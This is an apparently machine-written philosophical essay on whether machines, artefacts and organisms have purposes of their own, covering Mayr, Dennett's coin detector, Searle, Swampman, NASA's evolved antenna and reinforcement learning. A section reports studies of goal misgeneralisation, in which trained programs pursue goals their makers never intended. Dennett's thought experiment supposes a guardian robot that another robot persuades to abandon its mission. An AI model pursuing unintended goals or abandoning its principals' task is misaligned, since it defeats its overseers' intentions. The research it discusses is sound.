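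Sachs's view that purpose requires self-maintenance has a clear advantage when applied to machines, because we can examine a machine to see whether it maintains itself. If purpose required experience instead, we would have to know whether a machine feels anything before we could say whether it has goals, and we do not know how to find that out even for bacteria. A 1943 torpedo clearly fails the self-maintenance test, since it does nothing to keep itself in existence and explodes when it hits its target.

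But without experience, the argument about the patient is somewhat weaker. Suppose he is not thirsty and is lifting the glass to toast his daughter at her wedding. When he spills it, he still misses his own goal, though that goal, like the hunger striker's, is not survival. The goal seems to be his because he wants to toast her. The example does not show that the torpedo has a goal of its own, since as far as anyone can tell it has neither needs nor wants.

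### Mayr's programs

Some biologists wanted to keep talking about goals without assuming either inner experience, as Jonas did, or causes that come after their effects. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of living things, to make clear that he was not treating goals as causes. The psychologist Floyd Allport had already coined the word in 1937 for the study of people's trends of behaviour. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later defined it more precisely, calling a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program".

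Mayr credited cybernetics with a breakthrough, but he denied that feedback is the source of goals. A thermostat's feedback keeps a room near twenty degrees, but somebody has to choose that temperature. Feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise. In Mayr's view, something else has to set the goal and start the pursuit. He thought that in an organism this was the genetic program, the instructions in its DNA. The program exists before the behaviour it guides, so a future goal does not have to cause present behaviour.

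Mayr used the word "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end simply because of natural laws, such as a stone falling to the ground. A clock running down would presumably be teleomatic too, since no program specifies that it should stop.

Mayr also said that a program's origin is "an entirely independent matter" from its present operation. If he is right, the fact that people programmed a machine does not show that it lacks goals. His definition allows a torpedo in the water to behave teleonomically, though he added that a naval officer determines its target.

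Nahas objects that Mayr's program cannot be a source of intrinsic purpose, because programs are artefacts and get their purposes from whoever designs them. The programmer would have to be natural selection, which Mayr insisted has no goals. Pittendrigh later illustrated the difficulty by describing the genome as a program written by "Darwin's Demon", an imaginary being who does the selecting.

Mayr can avoid this objection, though, if "program" just means a material set of instructions that guides a process to an end, because that definition does not require a programmer. But washing machines then have goals in the same sense as bacteria. Mayr's account explains how a goal can influence behaviour before it is reached, but not whose goal it is, so both sides of the dispute about machine agency can accept it.

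### Systems that would adapt

More recently, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defined agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learnt that its customers had become more careful with money.

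Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it heads left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. The chance if it heads right is now only 0.3. A mouse that has had time to learn this will head left to end up on the right, while a mouse with a fixed habit of heading right will keep doing so.

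The method can also distinguish a system's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments can identify a system's decisions and goals, given certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best option open to them. This improves considerably on watching a torpedo's path, because an observer no longer has to guess the goal from where the behaviour ends.

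By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, similarly. The training process is an agent, but once training stops, the policy it produced generally is not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

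This sounds like the claim that a machine's purposes come from its makers, and it gives the right result for the 1943 torpedo. A torpedo with its rudder connected backwards steers away from ships for as long as it runs, whereas a sailor whose wheel had the same fault would soon learn to turn it the other way. The torpedo passes the test only if its engineers are counted with it.

But engineers could build a torpedo that makes a small turn, checks whether the error has grown, and reverses its steering if it has. For changes of this kind, the new torpedo would pass the test without its engineers. It would still head for ships only because a navy had chosen them as targets, and it would be no worse off if it missed. The test detects whether a system's behaviour depends on what its actions would bring about, but not whether the outcome matters to the system or who selected it. Kenton and colleagues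 want to know what artificial agents will try to do, so that people can avoid building dangerous ones. For that purpose, it may not matter much whose goal it is, since the second torpedo would be more dangerous to a ship's crew than the first either way.

The test is also a problem for the claim that the thermostat has no goal of its own *because* its goal-directedness comes from the process that created it. Suppose that a chemical that attracts *E. coli* became poisonous. A cell with the textbook mechanism would keep swimming towards it, as it does towards attractants it cannot digest. Over many generations, natural selection would probably favour cells that stayed away. So the bacterium would pass the test only together with its evolution, much as the thermostat passes only together with its designers. To say that only the bacterium has goals of its own, we would need some other difference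 between them, such as that the bacterium makes its own parts.

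## A vending machine moved to Panama, and where purposes finally come from

The coin detector in a vending machine is much simpler than a homing torpedo, but it too can apparently make mistakes. A standard American detector accepts quarters (25-cent coins) and rejects most other things. When it accepts a slug, a worthless metal disc of about the right size and weight, people naturally say it has mistaken the disc for a quarter. In the 1980s, Daniel Dennett asked what makes this a mistake, and his answer led him to conclude that people's purposes are borrowed, as the machine's are. If he was right, borrowed purposes cannot distinguish machines from agents.

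### An error that depends on the country

Panama's quarter-balboa has different writing and pictures from a US quarter. But quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. A standard vending machine cannot distinguish the two coins.

In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) describe a detector that goes into a physical state, Q, whenever it accepts a coin. In the United States, a Panamanian balboa that puts the detector into Q counts as a slug. Then somebody ships the detector to Panama and installs it in a soft-drink machine. Nothing inside the detector has changed, and balboas still put it into Q, but now they are the right coins and US quarters are the slugs.

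So the mechanism alone does not determine which coins it accepts by mistake. Neither do the laws of physics, which explain equally well why quarters and some slugs trigger Q. If Q simply meant "quarter, balboa or suitable slug", the detector could never make a mistake. Dennett and Haugeland say that it is a quarter detector only because its designers, builders, owners and users intend it to be one. Jonas similarly thought that a torpedo that misses its target fails to achieve the navy's purpose, not a purpose of its own.

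The very first balboa is a less clear case. Dennett thought it depends on why the detector is in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it because it would accept balboas, it detects balboas correctly from the first coin. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though the franchise holder may see a use for it minutes later. Dennett also imagined a counter that had reached 1,435,792 in America and that nobody reset before the move. It is hard to see how this could make accepting the next coin an error, since the counter would go up by one for either kind of coin.

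### Searle on original and derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way some things are about other things or directed at them. A belief can be about icebergs, for example, though an iceberg isn't about anything. The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon, but many philosophers think this is only because people who have heard of Napoleon use such marks to write about him. They call this derived intentionality, and say the writer's thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't have to come from anyone else.

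The American philosopher John Searle used this contrast to distinguish people from computers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he points out that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He thinks we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, and that we should not take such talk literally. In his view, the intentionality computers appear to have is likewise "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them.

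To support this, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, and he does not know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions about them. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

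Some researchers replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbols referred to hamburgers. His critics can insist that something in the man's head understands Chinese without his knowing it. Searle objects that their only reason for believing this is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. His objection leaves the critics with little support, but it does not show that they are wrong.

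Even if Searle is right about programs, his argument does not depend on whether agents or machines came first. He thinks brains produce intentionality through their particular biochemistry, much as bodies produce milk. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later explained linguistic meaning in terms of this more basic, biological intentionality. But he also holds that anything with the same causal powers as a brain would have intentionality, and he counts brains as machines. So if an engineer built something with those powers, it would have original intentionality, whatever she wanted it for.

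Van Moer complains that many philosophers confuse "original" with "intrinsic" intentionality. An aim that came from someone else is not original, but it can be intrinsic if it now depends only on the one who has it. For example, a woman who joined her teacher's campaign against a dam may continue it long after the teacher has lost interest. The detector in Panama differs because what counts as an error for it changes as soon as its users' plans change.

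### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett and Haugeland say the idea that artefacts have only derived intentionality is a "persuasive theme" and not really an argument. Dennett tested the idea on a much more capable machine.

Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way to live that long is to sleep until then in a refrigerated capsule. You could put the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans, because you will be unconscious. If other people have the same idea, it will also have to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. It may take up projects that last a hundred years. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one.

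Anyone who thinks that artefacts can have only derived intentionality must say that this robot merely seems to plan and decide. Dennett argued that they must then say something similar about us:

1. The robot exists to serve somebody else's ends.
2. If this makes a thing's aims derived, then the robot's aims are derived, however sophisticated it is.
3. Human beings are also products of a design process that serves other ends, because natural selection built us as vehicles for our genes.
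4. So our aims are derived too.

The third premise relies on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for genes. Our interests can diverge from those of our genes, just as the robot's plans can diverge from the sleeper's. People who decide not to have children are in some ways like the robot that leaves its capsule behind.

Dennett accepted the conclusion, writing that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. But we could also use the argument to reject the idea behind the second premise, that serving another's ends makes a thing's aims merely borrowed. That idea seems less certain than the claim that people have aims of their own.

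Either response weakens the argument that machines cannot be agents because people gave them their purposes. If everyone's aims are derived, having derived aims can't rule out the robot as an agent without ruling us out too. If ours are not derived even though we evolved to spread our genes, we need a further reason to say that the robot's are.

### Whether natural selection has purposes to lend

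The main reply to Dennett is that natural selection is not an agent and has no purposes, so nobody can get a purpose from it. An engineer wants the robot to protect the sleeper, but genes do not want anything, and evolution cannot look ahead.

Dennett agreed that natural selection has no foresight and does not represent anything, but thought it could still favour a design for one reason rather than another. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection favoured them for the pumping. Some enzymes correct errors when a cell makes proteins. They don't know they are doing this, but they exist because their ancestors' corrections were useful. Dennett's later paper *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* quotes a critic who complained in 1868 that, according to Darwin, one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how. Dennett embraced the idea. He concluded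 that if anything has intentionality that comes from no other source, it is natural selection.

This shows that a trait can have a reason that nobody has thought of. It is weaker evidence that natural selection has purposes. Suppose all the small stones in a bucket happen to be grey. A sieve lets them through because they are small, not because they are grey, but that doesn't give the sieve a purpose of its own. Dennett could answer that a sieve does not gradually build anything as elaborate as an eye. But if one round of sorting involves no purpose, it is unclear why millions of rounds would.

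However, this reply helps the sceptic about machines less than it may seem to. If natural selection has no purposes, then our own purposes arose without anyone supplying them. It would be odd if a process without aims could produce things with aims of their own while engineers could not, just because engineers have aims.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, draws a different criticism of Dennett from the philosophy of biology, questioning whether natural selection explains why we have the traits we do. Suppose an animal has two offspring, a female with a useful new trait and a male without it. The male dies, while the female survives and has a daughter with the same trait. Elliott Sober would say that mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and that her uncle's death is irrelevant. Others, including Neander, think that selection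 can help to explain such traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay argues that Dennett needs this second view to be right.

Nanay also argues that selection does not give organs their functions as straightforwardly as a designer gives a corkscrew its function. Selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not yours. To conclude that your heart is for pumping blood, we have to know that it is the same type of organ as theirs. We cannot use its function to show this, because the function is what we are trying to explain. We cannot use its shape either, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent is not enough, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share it but are different types of limb.

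If Nanay is right, Dennett shares this problem with anyone who explains the function of hearts by natural selection. The contrast with artefacts also assumes that a designer's plan is enough to give an artefact its function, which the detector in Panama makes doubtful. Nanay says explicitly that the argument does not show that computers cannot think. It removes one reason for treating robots like people without giving us a reason to treat them differently.

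### Jones's horse and the frog's pellet

Dennett's view also applies to human thought. Suppose someone secretly moves Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses are another species, and he sees one through a window. Does he wrongly think that it is a horse, or correctly think that it is one of the local animals? Dennett thought there might be no right answer, just as there is no hidden fact about what state Q means in a coin detector. Many philosophers believe there must be a right answer, even if nobody can find it out.

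Frogs raise a similar problem. If someone tosses a lead pellet past a frog, the frog may catch and swallow it. We could say the signal from its eye meant "fly" and was wrong, or that it meant "small dark moving thing" and was right. Dennett thought we have to interpret such signals by asking what they are good for, and that sometimes more than one interpretation fits equally well.

On the organisational account, a system has its own goals when its activity keeps it going. This can rule out some of these interpretations. Flies nourish the frog and lead does not, so catching the pellet is a mistake by the frog's own standard. The coin detector, by contrast, is no worse off when it accepts a slug. The account still doesn't tell us whether the frog's signal means "fly" or just "food".

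### A man made by lightning

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, since it has never met them. He also denied that it means anything by its words or has any thoughts, because it has no history of learning about the world.

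The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains both functions and thoughts by their history, accepts that a creature like this would lack them. On her view, even Swampman's heart is not *for* pumping blood, because it does not descend from earlier hearts. She replies that she is trying to discover what functions actually are, as chemists discovered what water is, and that such a theory need not match our intuitions about fantastic coincidences.

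This is a reasonable defence of a theory about how hearts and hammers came to have functions, but it is much harder to believe that Swampman has no aims. After a few hours he needs water, so he goes to the kitchen, and if the tap is dry he tries the one in the bathroom. He will die if he never finds water. On the organisational account, his search has a purpose because it helps keep him alive. Searle should agree that Swampman is trying to drink, because his brain has the same causal powers as Davidson's.

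History may still matter to what Swampman is thinking about. He seems to remember Davidson's friends, but a memory of someone plausibly has to come from meeting them. He can still want a drink, though, even if he is wrong about his whole past.

Now suppose lightning strikes a beach and produces an exact copy of the coin detector. A quarter puts it into Q, and so does a suitable slug. Neither response seems to be an error, at least until somebody finds a use for the detector. Swampman and this detector both lack a history, yet only Swampman seems to have aims. This suggests that history is not the main difference between people and coin detectors. And if an accidental copy of Davidson would have aims, a copy that an engineer made deliberately presumably would too.

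### What the detector is for

The theories discussed so far are meant to explain the aims of people and robots. Philosophers have a separate debate about where ordinary artefacts get their functions. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists several proposed sources, including designers' intentions, users' goals and an artefact's history of selection and use. To compare these, suppose the detector reaches Panama by mistake, the franchise holder then starts using it for balboas, and a factory later makes thousands of copies for the Panamanian market.

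If the designer's intention alone determines the function, the original detector will always be for quarters and the copies are for balboas, even though they are physically identical. This view explains why we ask a manufacturer what an unfamiliar part is for. But Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, reports the common criticism that designers' intentions cannot explain how artefacts acquire new functions through use.

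If use determines function, the original becomes a balboa detector when the franchise holder starts using it as one. That seems right, but the theory as it stands counts too many things as functions. A thief who feeds slugs into the machine is using the detector to get free drinks, and few people would say that this is its function. It is also hard to explain, on this theory, why a detector that never leaves its box seems to have a function although nobody has used it.

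Millikan and Beth Preston trace a thing's purpose to a history of reproduction. Roughly, its "proper function" is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why they were reproduced. Preston distinguishes this from what a thing is merely useful for at the moment. On her view, the original detector may be useful for accepting balboas in Panama, but its proper function is still to accept quarters. Copies get a new proper function once the factory keeps making them because earlier ones worked well with balboas. Dennett, who cited Millikan in support, thought the change could happen sooner, because the franchise holder's choice of the detector was already a kind of selection.

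A history of reproduction does not explain the function of the first coin detector, since it was not copied from an earlier one. Millikan allows new devices to get their functions from their makers' intentions, so her account still depends on the designer. Haidemariam adds that historical theories fit artificial systems imperfectly, because people engineer the selection.

The Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas combine parts of these theories. They start from use plans, which are series of actions with an object that are supposed to achieve some goal. On their theory, we can say that the detector's function is to accept balboas if:

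- we believe that it can accept them and that the plan works partly for this reason;
- we can justify these beliefs, for example by testing the detector;
- the people who developed the plan chose the detector for this ability and told others about the plan.

The detector gets its new function when the franchise holder works out how to sell drinks with it and explains this to the staff, not when it arrives by mistake. The thief's trick doesn't give the detector another function while he keeps it secret but, strangely, it apparently does if he teaches it to his friends.

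Most of these theories give designers, users or planners an essential role, so they support step 2 of the priority argument, that artefacts have purposes only because agents give them purposes. The exception is the account based on a history of reproduction, which can explain the functions of hearts without mentioning anyone's intentions. It might also apply to von Neumann's self-copying machines. Suppose one of their parts mends the casing, and later generations have this part because it kept earlier machines working long enough to copy themselves. Mending the casing would then be the part's proper function, even if the original engineer had wanted it for something else.

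### Nahas on functions and goals

Nahas argues that agents are essential to functions of every kind, including those of organs. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed that something performs a function when it makes a causal contribution to the goal of a goal-directed system. Suppose a bullet hits the Bible a soldier is carrying, and the Bible saves him. On Boorse's account the Bible was performing the function of stopping bullets, but most of us would say that the soldier was lucky.

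Nahas keeps the connection between functions and goals but adds that the goal must explain why the object plays its role. A soldier wears a helmet because he wants to stay alive. Without one, he might use a piece of scrap metal as a shield. Both are for stopping bullets, because his goal explains why he has them. His goal does not explain why he carries a Bible, so the Bible is not for stopping bullets, even if it happens to stop one.

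On this account, one object can have different functions for different agents, as when one person uses a rock as a hammer and another uses it as a doorstop. We often ask what the designer intended, but only because designers usually know what their products are good for.

The detector therefore has one function for its American designers and another for its Panamanian owner. It also has a function for the thief, which it performs when it accepts his slug, though it then fails to perform the owner's. Because the function depends on the user, there is no need to say exactly when the old one ends and the new one begins. If someone objects that getting free drinks is still not what the detector is for, Nahas could answer that the thief's use is wrong because the drinks are not his, which has nothing to do with functions.

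Nahas applies the same analysis to the black heron, which wraps its wings around its head while standing in shallow water. The shade attracts fish and makes them easier for the bird to see. The wings are for catching fish during this activity, and for flying or keeping warm during others.

In all these cases, the function depends on the goal. The soldier could want to stay alive even if he had no helmet, but nothing could be a means of staying alive if nobody had that goal. Nahas therefore concludes that agency comes before the functions of artefacts. This is a good argument for step 2, and it explains why both designers and users matter. It also gives us a way to resist Dennett's conclusion. If natural selection has no goals, it cannot have given us functions for our aims to depend on.

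### Whether the robot could be one of the agents

Nahas's analysis implies that if an artefact has a function, there must be some agent whose goal it serves. This does not rule out the artefact being an agent too, since it might also have goals of its own. A guide dog, for example, has a function for its owner but also has its own goals, such as getting food.

Suppose the robot has been carrying its sleeper for three hundred years when it gets caught in a hailstorm. It holds a sheet of metal over the capsule. If there had been no metal nearby, it would have used some planks. The sheet seems to be for something, just as the soldier's scrap metal was. A sceptic can say it is for the sleeper, whose wish to reach 2401 explains why the robot is there at all.

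This is harder to say if another robot has already persuaded ours to abandon the capsule, and ours is now using the sheet to protect its own batteries. The sleeper's wish explains why our robot exists but not why it is holding up the sheet. Unless the sheet serves the other robot or its owner, we have to conclude that the sheet either has no function or has one for our robot. If it has one for our robot, then our robot is an agent on Nahas's account.

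Nahas also holds that an agent pursues a way of life, in which its many activities fit together over its life cycle, and that this way of life comes from the organism's essence. If only organisms can have such an essence, the robot is not an agent and the sheet has no function for it. But the examples of the helmet and the rock do not support this claim about what agents are.

The robot finds energy, avoids danger and forms alliances, and these activities fit together to some extent. To decide whether they amount to a way of life, we would need to know more about the robot than that someone built it to guard a capsule. We would need to know, for example, whether it maintains itself as a heron does.

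## An antenna designed by simulated evolution, and purposes no one spelled out

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites that carried an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip. A computer program, not an engineer, had produced this shape by altering candidate shapes at random and keeping those that did well on a test. The engineers wrote the test and knew what the antenna as a whole was for, but none of them had decided what any one bend was for. If artefacts get their purposes from agents, as step 2 of the priority argument says, it is not obvious where the purposes of the bends came from.

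### How the antenna evolved

The satellites were part of Space Technology 5, a mission that tested new equipment and measured how solar activity affects the region of space where the Earth's magnetic field dominates. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide. It also had to send on one frequency, receive on another and work over a wide range of directions, which is a difficult combination.

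Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, encoded each candidate as a list of instructions for building an arm out of wire. One kind of instruction adds a straight piece of a given length and thickness. The others change the direction of the next piece. "Turn 30 degrees, then go forward 1 centimetre" produces a single straight wire, and longer lists produce arms with many bends and branches. The computer then copied the arm three times to make a four-armed antenna.

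One version of the method kept 200 of these lists at a time. A simulator calculated how each antenna would behave, and the better lists supplied the next generation, with random changes. The score had three parts, and a lower score was better:

F = V × G × D

V measures how much of the signal bounces back instead of leaving the antenna. G measures how far the signal falls short of a target strength, added up over many directions, and D depends on the number of directions in which it is below the minimum. Suppose V is 1.3 and the signal is strong enough in all but ten directions, where it is one decibel short of the target. Each of these adds 0.1 to G and 0.1 to D, so both rise from 1 to 2, and F is 5.2. If a mutation bends a wire and this fixes five of them, G and D both fall to 1.5 and F falls to about 2.9.

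Since nobody can bend wire perfectly, the computer scored each antenna several times with small random errors in its angles and thicknesses, and counted only the worst result.

The winning antenna met the requirements when the engineers built and tested it. Then NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, and the antenna also had to work in directions close to straight up, where four symmetrical arms leave a blind spot. Linden, Hornby and colleagues switched to a single arm without branches, changed how designs were scored, and had a new antenna in less than a month. This second antenna flew on the mission and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

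A contractor had meanwhile designed an antenna by conventional methods, with four wires wound into a helix. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38 per cent efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent, and one of each kind together achieved 80 per cent. The first evolved design took about three person-months, compared with five for the helix. The comparison is not entirely fair to the contractor, who was aiming for an especially strong signal near the horizon. The mission's managers also wanted this and were willing to relax the other requirements to get it.

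### Setting a test and setting a design

The engineers themselves chose the kind of antenna, fixed the thickness of the wire, and gave up the four arms for a reason they understood. So setting a test differs from setting a design only in degree. A council that asks for a bridge that can carry forty tonnes has set a test, and if it also asks for an arch, it has set part of the design.

Still, nobody specified the lengths and angles. Jason Lohn and colleagues say the first antenna had an "unusual organic-looking structure" that expert designers would probably not have produced. But human designers do not always know why their antennas work either. Lohn told MIT Technology Review that people learn antenna design entirely "through trial and error". A designer who bends a wire and keeps the bend because the signal improves is using the same method as the program, only more slowly.

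The purpose of the whole antenna is easy to trace to people. The engineers wanted to communicate with the satellites, and they chose this antenna because it would let them. On most theories of artefact function, that is enough to give the antenna its function, even though the engineers could not have described its shape beforehand. Similarly, a farmer who keeps the seeds of her sweetest melons can produce a sweeter variety without knowing any genetics.

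The antenna's parts are a harder case. Suppose one bend strengthens the signal halfway between the horizon and straight up, and earlier antennas with this bend scored better because of that. The bend is then there because of what it does, much as hearts are there because they pump blood. It seems to have a function, although nobody intended one.

Some things about the antenna have no function in this sense. The instructions for the first design included up to a dozen turns in a row where two would have been enough. Antennas that evolved with random errors worked over a broader range of frequencies than others, but the computer never scored them for this. The broader range, though more useful than the thumping of a heart, is a side effect in the same way.

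These cases are a problem for Neander's view that a designer's beliefs and hopes determine function, because no designer had any beliefs about the bend. They are less of a problem for Nahas, who thinks a thing has a function when somebody's goal explains why it plays its role. The engineers wanted a strong signal in certain directions, and this explains why the procedure kept the bend, even if none of them noticed it. Step 2 therefore still holds, but in a weaker form than the watchmaker example suggests, since people can give a part its function without knowing that the part exists.

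The computer selected antennas by their scores, which only approximated what the engineers wanted. To save time, the simulator treated the top of the satellite as an infinite metal surface. A design might have done well on that surface and badly on the real one, so the engineers checked the good designs again on a surface of the right size. If an antenna does well only on the test, people can throw it away. When a machine learns to *act* by doing well on a test, the same kind of mismatch can make the machine seem to have a different goal from its makers.

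### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. It then adjusts itself so that it tends to get more reward in future, without being told which action would have been right.

The difficulty is that a good action may bring no reward until much later. One common method, Q-learning, deals with this by keeping an estimate, Q, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every action, the program corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

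error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(next) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for a little less.

Suppose a robot in a hall can open the left door, which gives it 1 point and ends the game, or the right door, which gives it nothing but leads to a box worth 10 points. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the box, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the box rises to 5. The next time it takes the right door, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its estimate for that door rises to 2.25. The left door's estimate can never exceed 1, so the robot now favours the right door, though that door itself has never given it any points.

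### The runner that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

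After training the program, the researchers put the coin in random places. The program generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. It had apparently learnt to go right, which had worked perfectly in training. Other descriptions are possible, such as that it was heading for a tall wall, but further experiments supported the first one.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the program keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They distinguish it from incompetence by asking whether the behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of some reward or as an arbitrary fixed routine. They could calculate this in full only for a much simpler game.

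The reward was not at fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasise that this can happen even when the designers' feedback is correct. In one of their games, the player gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect the player but earn no points. A program trained on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues say only that the program's behaviour fits the goal of collecting shields, without assuming that it has an inner desire for them.

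This casts doubt on step 3, the claim that a machine's purposes are those of its makers or users. Nobody wanted a program that runs past coins. Yet the program does not seem simply broken, because it jumps over pits and dodges enemies to reach the end of the level. A clock that shows the wrong time does not usually do something else well. If the program has a goal at all, the best candidate is one that none of its makers had.

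The makers still strongly influenced the program's goal. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for the coin. Its odd goal therefore came partly from what they had left out of the training, but that does not make it their goal.

It can also be unclear what the makers' goal was. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem. This was a mistake if they had wanted it to find lines, but not if they had wanted it to find yellow things, and the training rewards fit both goals equally well. The coin detector that accepted both quarters and balboas raised the same problem. We could settle that case by asking what the detector's users wanted, but asking what the maze program's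 makers wanted would tell us only what the program was *supposed* to do.

### Dretske on what a state is for

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a system's internal states could acquire functions through learning that do not depend on anyone else. He insisted that an explanation of thought must not rely on other people's interpretations, which would be like making sweets out of someone else's sweets. *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes his passage on this at length.

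Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause of behaviour, as Ludwig explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993). When a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the heating, the cold is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat turn on the heating rather than the washing machine, in this case the person who connected the wires.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of it. At first this state has no effect on what the bird does. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. On Dretske's view, the state now has the function of indicating red pellets, because it came to control the pecking *because* it indicated them. If someone puts down a red bead, the state misrepresents it as a pellet. The bird's own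 experience connected the state to the pecking, whereas a person had to connect the thermostat to the heating.

In 1993, Dretske concluded that intelligence cannot be artificial, because whatever people build into a machine is not something it has learnt. He seems to overlook machines built to learn. A reply from the same year, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, goes further and suggests that we could give machines ready-made states that are destined to acquire the right representational properties.

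Ludwig has a more basic objection. According to Dretske, the bird's state has the function of indicating red pellets only once it causes pecking. So the function cannot explain how the state came to cause pecking. It came to do so because it indicated red pellets in the past. The objection is good if Dretske wanted the present content of a belief to explain behaviour, as Ludwig thinks he did, but it does not show that the state lacks the function.

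Ludwig also imagines a person who has existed for five minutes. We would readily explain her actions by citing her reasons, though she has had hardly any time to learn. Her case, like Swampman's, makes it hard to believe that agency always requires a history of learning.

### Butlin's minimal agents

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses Dretske's theory to argue that some programs are already agents in a minimal sense. He first argues that the theory's conditions for agency are too weak. AlexNet, a program for labelling photographs, learnt by comparing its answers with the correct ones. It learnt to answer "panda" when a certain pattern of activity occurs inside it because that pattern goes with pictures of pandas. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

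In Butlin's view, AlexNet can't do one thing for the sake of another, because its answers have no effect on which photograph comes next. The robot in the hall learns to open the right door because this leads to the box. Butlin proposes that an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and that this learning process must respond to how the agent's outputs affect later inputs and tend to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

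This also explains how a whole system can have goals when its parts only have functions. On Butlin's account, the evolved antenna has functional parts, because selection kept them for their effects, but it has no goals, because it never learnt to do one thing in order to be able to do another. A program that learns to play video games through rewards has both functional parts and goals.

In Butlin's account, whether a program is an agent depends on how it was trained. Suppose engineers record everything a reinforcement learner does, then use the recording as the right answers to train a second program to do exactly the same. Butlin says only the first is an agent, because only its training responded to the consequences of its own actions. He also says a reinforcement learner is still an agent after its engineers switch off its learning. Kenton and colleagues generally deny this, because such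 a program can no longer adapt.

It is hard to accept that only one of two programs is an agent if they behave identically in every situation, particularly if they also work the same way inside. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about Swampman, who on this view is not an agent when he first walks out of the swamp. Someone who finds that implausible can still agree that a machine can become an agent by learning for the sake of later results, but deny that this is the only way.

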